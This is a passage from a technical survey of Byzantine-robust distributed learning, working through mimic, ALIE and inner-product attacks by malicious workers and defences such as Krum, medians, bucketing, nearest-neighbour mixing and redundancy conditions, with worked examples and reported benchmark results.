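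Suppose four honest workers send −1 and four send +1, so the honest mean is 0. Two liars copy a worker that sends +1, so the server receives four values of −1 and six of +1. The plain average is then 0.2, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end returns 1/3.

If each worker has the loss (x − a)²/2, where a is that worker's value, the best model is 0. Training with the median ends at 1, where the honest workers' average loss is 0.5 above its minimum. Plain averaging ends at 0.2, where that loss is 0.02 above its minimum.

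Each copy is identical to an update that an honest worker sent, so any filter that rejects the copy based on its content also rejects the original. As argued earlier, a server cannot tell an unusual honest worker from a Byzantine one, and this attack exploits that limit.

A server could keep only one of each set of exact duplicates. That would stop the simplest version of the attack, but the liars could get around it by adding a little noise to their copies. Removing duplicates can also distort the average when honest workers happen to agree. If six honest workers send 0 and two send 8, keeping one of each value changes the average from 2 to 4.

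Momentum does not remove the bias either, because the copied worker's data shift its gradient away from the honest mean in much the same direction each round. When all workers hold similar data, the copied worker's gradient differs from the others mainly through random noise, so the copies push the model in different directions from round to round and much of the damage cancels.

### Which worker to copy

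The effect on a plain average is easy to calculate. If m is the honest mean and x is the copied vector, the average of all n vectors is

((n − f)m + fx)/n = m + (f/n)(x − m)

The average therefore moves by f/n times the copied worker's distance from the honest mean. In the example above, that is 2/10 × 1 = 0.2. Copying the worker furthest from the honest mean does the most damage to plain averaging.

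For robust rules, a more typical worker can be a better choice. In the original ten-worker example, two honest workers have a = 8 and six have a = 0, so the best model is 2. The two liars there already carry out a mimic attack, because they behave like a worker at 0. They could have copied a worker at 8 instead:

| Rule | Final model if the liars copy a 0 | Final model if the liars copy an 8 |
|---|---|---|
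| Plain average | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 2.67 |
| Median or Krum | 0 | 0 |

Copying an 8 does three times as much damage to the plain average as copying a 0, and the reverse is true for the trimmed mean. The median and Krum return 0 in both cases, because most workers are still at 0. Copies hurt these two rules most when honest workers form groups of nearly equal size, as with −1 and +1, because a few copies are then enough to change the majority.

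Karimireddy and colleagues give a practical method for choosing which worker to copy. For about one pass over the data, the liars observe the honest vectors and find the direction in which those vectors vary most. They then copy the worker whose vectors extend furthest along that direction. In later rounds the liars can switch to another worker whose vectors extend further, but they keep the direction fixed, so their bias still accumulates.

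A damaging target therefore differs from the honest mean in the same direction round after round, and has enough support from other workers for the rule to accept it. *Exploit Gradient Skewness* (2025) points out that mimic and several related attacks are not designed to exploit skewness, where most honest values lie on one side of the mean and a few lie far out on the other. The ten-worker example is skewed, and copying a 0 adds more values to the side that the robust rules already favour.

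When a model has many parameters, attackers can do damage by copying even an ordinary worker. Karimireddy and colleagues simulate honest workers' vectors with d entries, each −1 or +1 at random. Any two such vectors differ in about half their entries, so the squared distance between them is about 2d. For example, if 20 honest workers sent vectors like this, five liars could all copy one of them.

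Krum scores each vector here using its 18 nearest neighbours. An honest vector that nobody copied scores about 18 × 2d = 36d. The copied vector scores only about 13 × 2d = 26d, because five of its neighbours are identical to it and add zero distance. Krum therefore returns the copied vector, whose squared error is about equal to the honest variance. The plain average's squared error is (5/25)², or 4%, of the honest variance.

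The coordinate-wise median also follows the copied worker closely. In each entry, the copied worker and its five imitators send the same value, so the median matches them if at least seven of the other 19 workers do too, which happens about 92% of the time. If all 25 workers were honest and sent independent random vectors, the median would match any particular worker in only about 58% of entries. In the simulations, the geometric median did slightly better than Krum and the coordinate-wise median, but all three had a larger error than plain averaging.

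### A test on sorted digits

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. Every digit was about equally common in the full dataset. In one version, each worker had a random mix of digits. In the other, they sorted the images so that each honest worker had images of little more than one digit. They trained for 600 rounds without momentum.

| Rule | Accuracy when workers' data are alike | Accuracy when data are sorted by digit |
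|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Centered clipping | 93.16% | 91.53% |
| Geometric median | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Krum | 90.36% | 37.33% |

Every rule stayed above 90% when the workers' data were alike. With sorted data, the three rules that follow the majority lost between 14 and 53 percentage points, while plain averaging lost less than one.

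Plain averaging did well because the attack only changes the workers' weights. The copied worker's weight rises from 5% to 24% and every other honest worker's weight falls from 5% to 4%, so the model still learns every digit. A copy also can't be further from the honest mean than the furthest honest worker, a limit similar to the one on false labels. But liars who expect plain averaging can send an extreme vector instead of a copy.

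Centered clipping behaves much like plain averaging if its radius is large enough to leave most vectors unclipped, which probably explains its result here.

The table does not separate the damage done by the copies from the damage done by sorting the data, because it includes no run with sorted, balanced data and only honest workers. The earlier results on unbalanced data show that Krum and the medians can lose accuracy even when every worker is honest, so some of Krum's fall to 37% may come from the sorting rather than the attack.

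### False vectors within the honest spread

Instead of copying a worker, liars can invent a vector that is no more unusual than an honest one. The best-known attack of this kind is A Little Is Enough (ALIE). For each parameter, the liars estimate the mean μ and standard deviation s of the honest values, and all of them send

μ − z × s

The number z sets the strength of the attack. A majority of 25 workers is 13, so to form one, five attackers need eight honest workers whose values are further below the mean than their own. Those eight are 40% of the 20 honest workers. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, 40% of them are more than about 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, so z is about 0.25.

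Sorted from lowest to highest, the 25 values are then eight honest ones, five false ones and twelve more honest ones. The median is the thirteenth value, which is false. With more liars, z can be larger, because fewer honest values need to lie beyond the false ones. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives a z of about 1.5 for 24 liars among 50 workers.

Distance-based filters do not catch these vectors. With z = 0.25, the false vector is a quarter as far from the honest mean as a typical honest vector, so a filter strict enough to remove it would remove most honest vectors first. Krum selects a vector close to many others, so it tends to select the false one.

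The damage grows with the standard deviation of the honest workers' gradients, so differences in their data help the liars. Suppose the gradient noise in one parameter has a standard deviation of 1, and the workers' true gradients differ with a standard deviation of 2. The variances add up to 5, so the total standard deviation is 2.24 and the liars can shift the median by 0.56. Momentum with β = 0.9 multiplies the noise variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β), or about 0.05, but the shift only falls to 0.50. If all workers held the same data, momentum would reduce the shift from 0.25 to 0.06.

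A server that keeps a record of past messages can detect ALIE when honest workers hold the same data. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the server tracks how far each worker's accumulated gradients drift from a typical worker's. Over 400 rounds, a constant shift of 0.25 standard deviations adds up to 100 standard deviations, while an honest worker's random noise typically adds up to only 20. The attackers eventually cross a threshold, and the server excludes them.

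When workers hold different data, honest workers drift steadily too. If most of the spread comes from the data, a typical honest worker drifts about four times as fast as a Byzantine worker using z = 0.25, so the threshold would exclude the honest worker first. A Byzantine worker that uses the mimic attack has the same record as the honest worker it copies.

Inner product manipulation (IPM), also known as Fall of Empires, hides a different false vector within the spread of honest vectors. The liars send a small negative multiple of the honest mean, such as −0.1 times it. If the honest mean has length 1 and honest vectors are typically 3 away from it, the false vector is only 1.1 away. With five liars among 25 workers, the plain average still points in the right direction and has 78% of the honest mean's length. But if a robust rule returns the false vector, the model takes a small step in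 a direction that increases the loss.

IPM becomes easier to hide as training approaches a solution. The mean of the honest gradients shrinks towards zero, but the individual gradients can stay far apart because a different model fits each worker's data best.

*ProDiGy* (2025) compares defences on CIFAR-10 with three malicious workers out of ten. When all workers' data followed the same distribution, five rules had a worst accuracy of around 80% if combined with momentum, several local training steps and nearest-neighbour mixing. When the data differed between workers, neither momentum nor local steps helped consistently, and malicious workers colluding through the ALIE or IPM attacks could manipulate many of the defences.

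### Adjusting the attack to the data

A wider spread among honest workers does not always strengthen an attack. Suppose 18 honest workers send 0 for a parameter and two send 10, perhaps because only those two have images of a rare digit. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the five attackers, using ALIE with z = 0.25, send 0.25. The median is still 0, because 18 of the 25 values are 0. The calculation of z assumed a normal distribution, but these values are far from normal.

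*Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) describes a related problem for an attack that concentrates its changes on selected parameters. When workers' data differed, the estimated variance at some of these parameters became extremely large, so the attack had to use a smaller multiple of the standard deviation and did less damage. Limiting the effect of the extreme estimates made the attack much stronger again.

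The attacker can therefore gain a lot by adapting an older attack to mixed data. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, recalibrates ALIE and IPM to the variance of honest gradients in this setting. Both attacks became significantly more effective and often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum, which the paper classes as specialized for mixed data.

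Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr introduced Min-Max and Min-Sum. *Exploit Gradient Skewness* explains that both attacks search for the largest change to an honest gradient that keeps the false vector within the honest variance. This search takes extra computation, and the stress-test paper describes many attacks designed for mixed data as impractical because they need such a search or access to honest gradients. Recalibrated ALIE and IPM are simpler, so their success suggests that a realistic attacker may not need a specialized method.

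The workshop version of *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* divided data among workers in several ways and also found that heterogeneity helps attackers. It warns that tests with poorly calibrated attacks can make a defence look safer than it is. For example, a defence that withstands ALIE at a fixed z of 0.25 may fail when the attacker chooses z to suit the actual honest gradients.

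### How mimic compares with other attacks

Allouah and colleagues tested mimic alongside four other attacks on MNIST. Four of the 17 workers were liars, and the workers' data differed greatly (α = 0.1). Label flipping is the 9 − b attack from the previous section, and in sign flipping the liars sent the negative of the honest mean. The table gives the accuracy of each rule without pre-aggregation. Plain averaging without any liars reached 98.0%.

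| Rule | ALIE | IPM | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 10.3% | 12.8% | 51.2% | 86.8% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% | 65.6% | 93.9% | 57.9% | 96.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% | 28.0% | 64.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 27.5% | 89.8% |

Mimic did the least damage of all the attacks to three of these four rules used alone, and to all eight combinations of a rule with bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing. ALIE did less damage than mimic to the fourth rule used alone, the coordinate-wise median. Krum's accuracy under mimic was 87%, compared with 37% in the test by Karimireddy and colleagues.

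Several differences could explain the gap between the two Krum results. Allouah and colleagues used momentum of 0.9, and their Dirichlet split gave many workers more than one digit. They also reported the highest accuracy reached at any point in 800 rounds, so a model that briefly reached 87% and then got worse would still score 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues instead averaged accuracy over the last 150 rounds.

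The comparison between attacks also favoured ALIE and IPM. In every round, Allouah and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each of these two attacks and used the one that moved the rule's output furthest from the honest mean. Mimic has no strength to adjust, only a worker to copy, and they chose that worker with Karimireddy and colleagues' method, which does not depend on the server's rule.

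Mimic may be much stronger if the Byzantine workers choose a better worker to copy. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) have them copy the honest outlier with the most other honest vectors around it. Like ALIE, this places the false vectors between the honest mean and the most extreme honest vectors, which then look more suspicious than the false ones. This variant was often the most damaging of the same five types of attack, both against rules without pre-aggregation and against rules with bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing.

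Erbani and colleagues tested four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 17 workers, of which two to eight were liars. Eight liars are 47% of the workers, compared with 24% in the table above, so their copies can form a majority with support from very few honest workers. Erbani and colleagues also averaged accuracy over the whole of training, which reflects slow progress and temporary failures that the maximum accuracy would not show.

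Mimic did more damage in their tests even though they used α between 0.3 and 3, which makes workers' data more alike than α = 0.1 does and should weaken the attack. The choice of worker, the number of liars and the measure of accuracy are more likely reasons than heterogeneity, but the two studies differ in all three, so their results don't show how much each one matters.

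## Averaging gradients before aggregating them

A few copies of one honest worker's vector can mislead a median because each vector represents only one worker's data. Pre-aggregation averages groups of received vectors, so that each average represents several workers, and then applies a robust rule to the averages. Averages of honest vectors lie closer together than the vectors themselves, which reduces the rule's error. However, one false vector can corrupt every average that includes it.

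The two main methods are bucketing, which averages vectors in random groups, and nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which averages each vector with those closest to it.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing in the same paper as the mimic attack. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It shuffles the n received vectors at random.
2. It cuts the shuffled list into buckets of s vectors each. The last bucket may be smaller.
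3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule to these averages, of which there are about n/s.

An earlier version of the paper used resampling instead. The server made s copies of every vector and distributed them among n buckets of size s, so the rule still had n inputs. In a test with 24 workers, three of them Byzantine, the two methods converged at almost the same rate. Karimireddy and colleagues switched to bucketing because it gives the rule fewer inputs.

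The lemma shows that averaging brings honest vectors closer together but can increase the share of vectors that are contaminated. Suppose the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most ρ². If vectors are averaged in buckets of s, the expected squared distance between the averages of two entirely honest buckets is at most ρ²/s, and each average equals the honest mean in expectation. But a single Byzantine worker can set its bucket's average to any value. If the f Byzantine workers all land in different buckets, they contaminate f of the roughly n/s averages, so the contaminated share rises from f/n to about s × f/n.

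### Choosing the bucket size

The bucket size s must be small enough to keep the share of contaminated buckets below what the aggregation rule can tolerate. Karimireddy and colleagues set s by dividing the largest tolerable share by f/n, the share of Byzantine workers, and rounding down. For the medians, the largest tolerable share is just under one half, so s is about n/(2f). Their proof for Krum requires a share below one quarter, which halves the bucket size.

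With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, the formula for the medians gives a bucket size of s = 2. The server then has 13 buckets, of which the Byzantine workers can contaminate at most five. With s = 3 it would have only nine buckets, and five contaminated ones would be a majority. Once more than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, s falls to 1 and bucketing only shuffles the vectors.

Buckets this large give the right order of error. A median's squared error is at most a constant times the variance of its inputs, and bucketing divides that variance by about n/(2f), so the squared error is at most a constant times (f/n) × ρ². With 99 workers, including five Byzantine ones, s = 9 divides the variance by nine and leaves 11 buckets, of which at most five are contaminated.

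Karimireddy and colleagues prove this order of error for Krum and the geometric median. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters, but they suspect this dependence comes from how they measure the variance. The later analysis behind the robustness coefficient κ removed it.

### An example with ten workers

In the earlier mimic example, four honest workers send −1, four send +1, and two Byzantine workers copy one of the workers sending +1. The honest mean is 0, but the median of all ten values is 1.

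Now suppose the server puts the ten values into random pairs. Both members of a pair are +1 with probability 6/10 × 5/9 = 1/3, and both are −1 with probability 4/10 × 3/9 = 2/15. With the remaining probability, 8/15, a pair has one of each and averages 0.

The median of the five pair averages is 0 unless the two values in every pair are equal. In that case, three pairs average +1 and two average −1, so the median is still 1. This happens in one shuffle out of 21, so the expected squared error falls from 1 to about 0.05.

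The liars do more damage if they send extreme values instead of copying an honest worker. If both send 1,000, every pair with a liar in it has a huge average, so the median is often the largest of the three remaining averages. The median is 1 in 54% of shuffles and 0 in the rest, which makes the expected squared error 0.54. Bucketing still helps, but the mimic attack is a poor test of it, because a copy shifts its bucket's average only slightly, whereas an extreme vector largely determines it.

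### Tests with pairs

Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiments on sorted data with s = 2. The table shows accuracy with bucketing and, in brackets, the change in percentage points compared with the same rule without bucketing.

| Rule | Rare digits, no liars | Balanced digits, mimic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.27% (+3.4) | 53.15% (+15.8) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.59% (+15.2) | 78.60% (+14.3) |
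| Geometric median | 97.34% (+14.7) | 91.17% (+12.2) |
| Centered clipping | 98.75% (0.0) | 92.56% (+1.0) |

Without Byzantine workers, accuracy with the coordinate-wise median rose from 80.36% to 95.59%, high enough to show that the model had learned some of the rarer digits. Under the mimic attack, accuracy with the geometric median rose from 78.93% to 91.17%, close to its level when workers' data were alike.

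Krum's accuracy under the attack rose only from 37.33% to 53.15%. Krum still returns a single input, which is now the average of two workers' gradients, and each honest worker had data for little more than one digit. The proof for Krum also does not cover this setting, because five Byzantine workers can contaminate five of the 13 buckets, or 38%.

In another test, with 20 workers, Krum alone almost always selected a worker with flipped labels. With buckets of two or three, it selected workers more evenly.

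Karimireddy and colleagues also tested five attacks on 25 workers and found that averaging gradients in pairs improved almost every aggregation rule under every attack. With 53 workers and centered clipping, larger buckets sped up training under inner product manipulation (IPM), but pairs were good enough. They recommended using centered clipping in practice, or the geometric median with bucketing and momentum if a suitable clipping radius is hard to find.

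### Objections to random groups

Allouah and colleagues object in *Fixing by Mixing* that bucketing reduces the variance only on average over shuffles. For any given shuffle, there are honest vectors whose variance bucketing does not reduce. This happens in the one bad shuffle in 21 above, where every pair contains two equal values, so the averages are as far apart as the original numbers. The server's random choices therefore add uncertainty even when workers send exact gradients.

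Shuffling can put every liar in a separate bucket, and with small buckets it usually does. If 17 workers include four liars and the server forms eight pairs and one single, about 66% of shuffles separate all four liars. They then contaminate four of the nine buckets, or 44%, although they are only 24% of the workers.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed NNM to remove the dependence on luck. For each received vector, the server:

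1. measures the distance from that vector to all n vectors, including itself;
2. selects the n − f closest;
3. replaces the vector with their average.

The server then applies a robust rule to the n new vectors. The procedure is deterministic. A false vector does not affect an honest vector's mixture as long as n − f honest vectors are closer to that honest vector than the false one is.

In the ten-worker example, each vector is replaced by the average of the eight vectors nearest to it, counting itself. If the two liars send +1, each +1 is averaged with five other +1s and two −1s, which gives 0.5. Each −1 is averaged with three other −1s and four +1s, which gives 0. The median of the six 0.5s and four 0s is 0.5. If the liars send 1,000 instead, the eight vectors nearest to any honest vector are the honest ones, so every honest vector's average is 0.

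| What the two liars send | Median alone | Median after bucketing | Median after NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a +1 | 1 | 0 in 95% of shuffles, otherwise 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 in 46% of shuffles, otherwise 1 | 0 |

Bucketing does better against the copies and NNM against the extreme values. If the liars choose whichever of these two attacks causes more error, the expected squared error is 0.54 with bucketing and 0.25 with NNM.

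NNM requires more computation than the coordinate-wise median because the server has to compare every pair of vectors. With n workers and d parameters, the work is of order dn² for NNM and dn for the median. Krum already requires work of order dn², and Allouah and colleagues suggest that approximate search methods could reduce it. Erbani and colleagues consider the amount of computation prohibitive for large-scale training.

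### Why mixing neighbours helps

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, the same rule after NNM has a coefficient κ′ with

κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

The proof compares each honest vector's mixture with the honest mean:

1. Both are averages of n − f vectors, and the two groups can differ in at most f members. Most terms therefore cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.
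2. Any liar in the mixture has displaced an honest vector that was at least as far away. This limits the damage, and the squared distance from the mixture to the honest mean is at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from the original vector to the honest vectors.
3. Averaged over all honest workers, that last distance is twice the honest variance. The variance of the honest mixtures plus the squared shift in their mean is therefore at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance.
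4. The rule adds an error of at most κ times the variance of the mixtures. Combining this with the shift in the mean gives the factor κ + 1.

If κ stays near a constant, as it does for Krum and the medians, κ′ falls in proportion to f/n. With one Byzantine worker among 100, the geometric median's guarantee improves from κ of about 4.1 to κ′ of about 0.41. This guarantee holds for every set of vectors, whereas the bucketing lemma holds only in expectation.

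The bound is less useful when liars are more common. It is smaller than κ only if

f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ)

and the right-hand side is always below 1/9. With 17 workers, the lemma improves the geometric median's guarantee for one liar, from 4.6 to 2.8. For two liars it gives 6.7 instead of 5.3, and for four liars 23 instead of 8.3.

### Bucketing and NNM on MNIST

Allouah and colleagues also tested bucketing and NNM in the MNIST experiment described in the previous section, where four of the 17 workers were Byzantine and α = 0.1. They ran each combination with five random seeds. The table shows each rule's accuracy under the attack that harmed it most.

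| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

With bucketing, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean have identical results because the trimmed mean drops four of the nine bucket averages from each end, which leaves only the median.

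NNM had the best worst case for every rule, but it was not the best method under every attack. For the geometric median, bucketing was better than NNM under label flipping, sign flipping and mimic. Under A Little Is Enough (ALIE), the geometric median reached 92% alone, 81% with NNM and 40% with bucketing.

The lemma does not explain NNM's gains here. With 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, 8f/(n − f) is about 2.5, so the guarantee is weaker after mixing than before. The theory also doesn't explain why NNM raised the trimmed mean's worst accuracy by more than 50 points, since the trimmed mean already has the optimal order of κ without it. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain this.

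The small example shows how loose the bound can be. When the two liars copy a +1, the variance of the honest mixtures and the squared shift of their mean are each 0.0625. The total is 0.125, compared with the lemma's bound of 2.

On CIFAR-10, with two Byzantine workers among 17, the ALIE attack reduced the accuracy of both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median with bucketing to about 10% when α = 1. With more similar data (α = 10), the coordinate-wise median stayed at 10% and the geometric median barely reached 30%. NNM did much better in both cases. Allouah and colleagues also found that NNM's errors, relative to the spread of the honest vectors, were consistently lower and varied less from round to round.

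The bucket size may have disadvantaged bucketing in this comparison. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean again gave identical results, which happens with buckets of four but not with pairs. The test therefore probably used buckets of four, the largest size the theory allows, while Karimireddy and colleagues had found pairs sufficient. The attacks were also stronger than those in the original bucketing tests, which fixed the strengths of ALIE and IPM instead of tuning them each round.

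### Later comparisons

Erbani and colleagues also compared the two methods in their 2025 tests, again with 17 workers. The table gives their MNIST results at α = 0.3 under the worst of five attacks. Each figure is an average over four rules and over all of training.

| Liars | No mixing | Bucketing | NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.3% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 70.7% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| 6 | 29.5% | 29.5% | 49.6% |
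| 8 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 18.1% |

With two or four Byzantine workers, bucketing was almost as good as NNM. This differs from the 2023 result for four Byzantine workers, but the workers' data differed less here, and averaging results over aggregation rules can hide one rule's failure. With six or eight Byzantine workers, the bucket size fell to 1, so bucketing had no effect. NNM still helped, but accuracy was poor.

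The gap was wider on CIFAR-10. With four Byzantine workers and α = 0.3, accuracy averaged over the attacks was 36.7% without mixing, 37.5% with bucketing and 48.7% with NNM.

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on MNIST with 20 workers. Half of the data was shuffled evenly among the workers and the rest was sorted by digit. Under a strong version of IPM, rules with bucketing failed with more than four liars, although the same rules without it tolerated at least six. This fits the theory, since five liars can contaminate half of the ten pairs. Rules with NNM still had high accuracy with nine liars, far beyond the range where the lemma guarantees any improvement.

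With six Byzantine workers, NNM helped most rules when no more than 60% of the data was sorted by digit, but the rules failed when the share exceeded 80%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to false vectors entering the mixtures. As honest vectors move further apart, a false vector is more likely to be among an honest vector's nearest neighbours.

NNM is nevertheless common in newer algorithms. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum and Variance Reduction* (2026) applies it before the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) adapts the analysis of NNM to a definition of robustness without squared distances. This adaptation requires an extra assumption about the honest vectors.

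Gaucher and colleagues place NNM in a wider family of methods. They note that the server in effect simulates one round of communication between workers, in which each worker moves towards a robust combination of the others' vectors. Other ways of combining the vectors, such as clipping, can then replace averaging the nearest neighbours.

### Rules that aim for the same order without mixing

Wang and colleagues propose an aggregation rule that needs no mixing step. It resembles centered clipping, but when a vector is further than the radius τ from the current guess, the server ignores the vector instead of shortening the difference between the two. The rule is named "truncated quadratic" after the loss it minimizes, which grows with the squared distance up to τ and then stays constant.

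Clipping and truncation give different results on the five numbers from the start: 1, 2, 3, 10 and the false 84. The honest mean is 4. Starting from 2 with τ = 10, repeated clipping settles at 6.5 because the false value still contributes a clipped difference of 10 at each step. The truncated rule excludes the false value and reaches 4. With τ = 3, the truncated rule also excludes the honest 10 and stays at 2, while clipping settles at 4. Truncation removes the bias from distant false values, but if the radius is too small, it also excludes honest workers whose values are unusual.

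Wang and colleagues prove that their rule has

κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))), where δ = f/n

This has the optimal order when liars are rare. The table compares the proven values of κ for several rules.

| Rule | 1% liars | 10% liars | 20% liars | 40% liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Gaucher and colleagues' clipping rule | 0.02 | 0.29 | 1 | No guarantee |
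| Truncated quadratic | 0.05 | 1 | 4 | 79 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Geometric median with NNM | 0.41 | 5.4 | 16 | 197 |

The truncated rule therefore has no clear theoretical advantage over the trimmed mean. Its guarantee also assumes a radius calculated from the honest workers' mean and variance. The server doesn't know these values, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from the median of each parameter and the typical deviation from that median. On MNIST, the estimated radius worked about as well as the exact one.

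The rule's experimental results are stronger. With seven Byzantine workers out of 20 and half the data sorted, its worst accuracy across six attacks was 91.5%, while no other rule used without mixing had a worst accuracy above about 66%. It also beat the other rules when they were combined with bucketing or NNM, but Wang and colleagues report that comparison only for IPM. With seven Byzantine workers, their version of IPM sends vectors about six times the length of the honest mean, and truncation is designed to remove such large outliers.

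In the same test, the truncated rule did slightly worse than the clipping-type rule against attacks that hide among honest workers. It reached 94.1% under mimic and 91.5% under ALIE, while the clipping-type rule reached 96.0% and 94.3%. Truncation does not protect against false vectors inside the radius, because it counts them in full.

*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) introduces a related rule, the Centered Truncated Mean. It has a squared error of order (f/n) × ρ² if the server has suitable side information about where the honest vectors lie. As with centered clipping, the guarantee depends on information that the server may not be able to get from the received vectors alone.

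### Reaching the error floor

Bucketing, NNM and the newer rules can bring the error down to the order of the unavoidable floor, (f/n)G², but they do not lower that floor. Mixing makes the server's inputs more alike without changing the workers' data or their true gradients, and it provides no new information about which workers are honest.

In the original ten-worker example, two workers are at 8 and eight are at 0. Averaging random pairs gives either one 8 and four 0s or two 4s and three 0s, and the median is 0 in both cases. NNM turns each 8 into 2 and leaves the 0s unchanged, so the median is still 0. The truncated rule with its estimated radius also ends at 0 when it starts from the plain average. If the workers at 8 are honest, the best model is still 2, so all three methods have an error of 2, the same as the median alone.

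Lowering the floor requires making the honest gradients more alike. Erbani and colleagues do this by having each worker multiply its loss on an image by q/p, where p is the share of that image's class in the worker's own data and q is the class's share in a target distribution that all workers use. If sevens make up 40% of a worker's data but 10% of the target, each seven counts a quarter as much. When every worker has images of every class and images of a given class are similar across workers, the honest gradients become nearly equal. If the target matches the class shares in the combined data, the best model stays the same.

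In the MNIST test above with six Byzantine workers, the worst accuracy was 49.6% with NNM alone, 77.6% with this reweighting alone, and 78.9% with both. When the Byzantine workers also sent false class shares to distort the target, reweighting alone still reached 75.9%.

Reweighting cannot supply images that a worker does not have. If each worker holds a single digit and the target gives all ten digits equal weight, every honest gradient is multiplied by 0.1. The gradients still point in different directions, and the differences between them are as large relative to their lengths as before.

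## Conditions under which exact convergence returns

The impossibility argument depends on two situations that look identical to the server but have different best models. Exact convergence becomes possible when no such pair can arise. Limiting how honest workers' losses can differ may ensure this, as may giving the server information that does not come from the workers. Other methods change the goal of training or rely on a good starting model, which can greatly improve accuracy but does not remove the error floor for the honest loss.

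### Redundant data

In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) showed that, for convex, differentiable losses, an algorithm can always minimize the honest loss exactly if and only if 2f-redundancy holds. This condition means that any n − 2f honest workers have the same best models as any larger group of honest workers.

The number n − 2f arises because the server does not know which workers are Byzantine. Any n − f workers it trusts may include up to f Byzantine ones, so only n − 2f are guaranteed to be honest. If the data of those n − 2f workers does not determine the best model, the f Byzantine workers can join them to form a group that looks honest but has a different best model.

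The original ten-worker example fails this test. When workers 1 to 8 are honest, their best model is 2, but the best model for the six (n − 2f) honest workers other than 1 and 2 is 0. Redundancy limits the fourth premise of the impossibility argument by restricting what data honest workers can have. The drawback is that no group of f honest workers may hold information that the others lack and that changes the best model.

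Some sensing tasks meet the condition. Suppose ten sensors locate an object, five measuring its east–west position and five its north–south position, all without noise. If two sensors send false readings, at least three honest ones remain for each direction. Removing any two more still leaves at least one for each, so any six honest sensors determine the location. With only four north–south sensors, the condition would fail, because two could send false readings and the other two could be removed.

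For convex, differentiable losses, redundancy also means that one model minimizes every honest worker's loss. Gupta and Vaidya prove this by taking a group of n − 2f honest workers and replacing one of them with another honest worker. At the overall best model, the group's gradients sum to zero both before and after the swap, so the two swapped workers must have equal gradients there. This holds for every pair, so all the honest gradients are equal, and since they sum to zero, each one is zero.

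Exact convergence requires more than a shared best model. The two least-squares workers from earlier share one, but adding a Byzantine worker makes n − 2f equal to one. Each honest worker's data would then have to determine the answer alone, which is impossible for the worker with input 0.

### Approximate redundancy

Measurement noise is enough to break exact redundancy. Liu and colleagues therefore define (2f, ε)-redundancy, under which removing up to f workers from any group of n − f moves the best model by at most ε. They prove that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee a result within distance ε of the best model only if this condition holds. If it holds, an algorithm can guarantee a result within 2ε.

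Their algorithm for the 2ε guarantee has three steps:

1. Every worker sends its whole loss function.
2. For each group of n − f workers, the server finds the best model and its largest distance from the best model of any subgroup of n − 2f.
3. The server returns the best model of the group for which this largest distance is smallest.

For the honest group, that distance is at most ε, so it is also at most ε for the chosen group. The two groups share at least n − 2f workers. The output is within ε of the best model for the shared workers, and that model is within ε of the honest optimum.

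In the ten-worker example, removing workers 1 and 2 moves the best model by 2, so ε is 2. The proof of the lower limit places the liars on the opposite side of the majority, as in the earlier variant where workers 9 and 10 act as if a = −8 and an error of 2 is unavoidable. Given these reports, the algorithm chooses a group with one worker at 8, one at −8 and six at 0. It returns 0, which has the smallest possible worst-case error even though the group includes a liar.

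Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm requires too much computation to be practical. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, the server must examine 45 groups, each with 28 subgroups. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, there are more than 10²⁰ groups.

They also analyse comparative gradient elimination, a cheap rule that drops the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. Suppose no honest loss has a curvature above L_max, and the average loss of every group of n − f honest workers has a curvature of at least μ in every direction. If

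α = 1 − (f/n)(1 + 2L_max/μ)

is positive, the final distance from the honest optimum is at most

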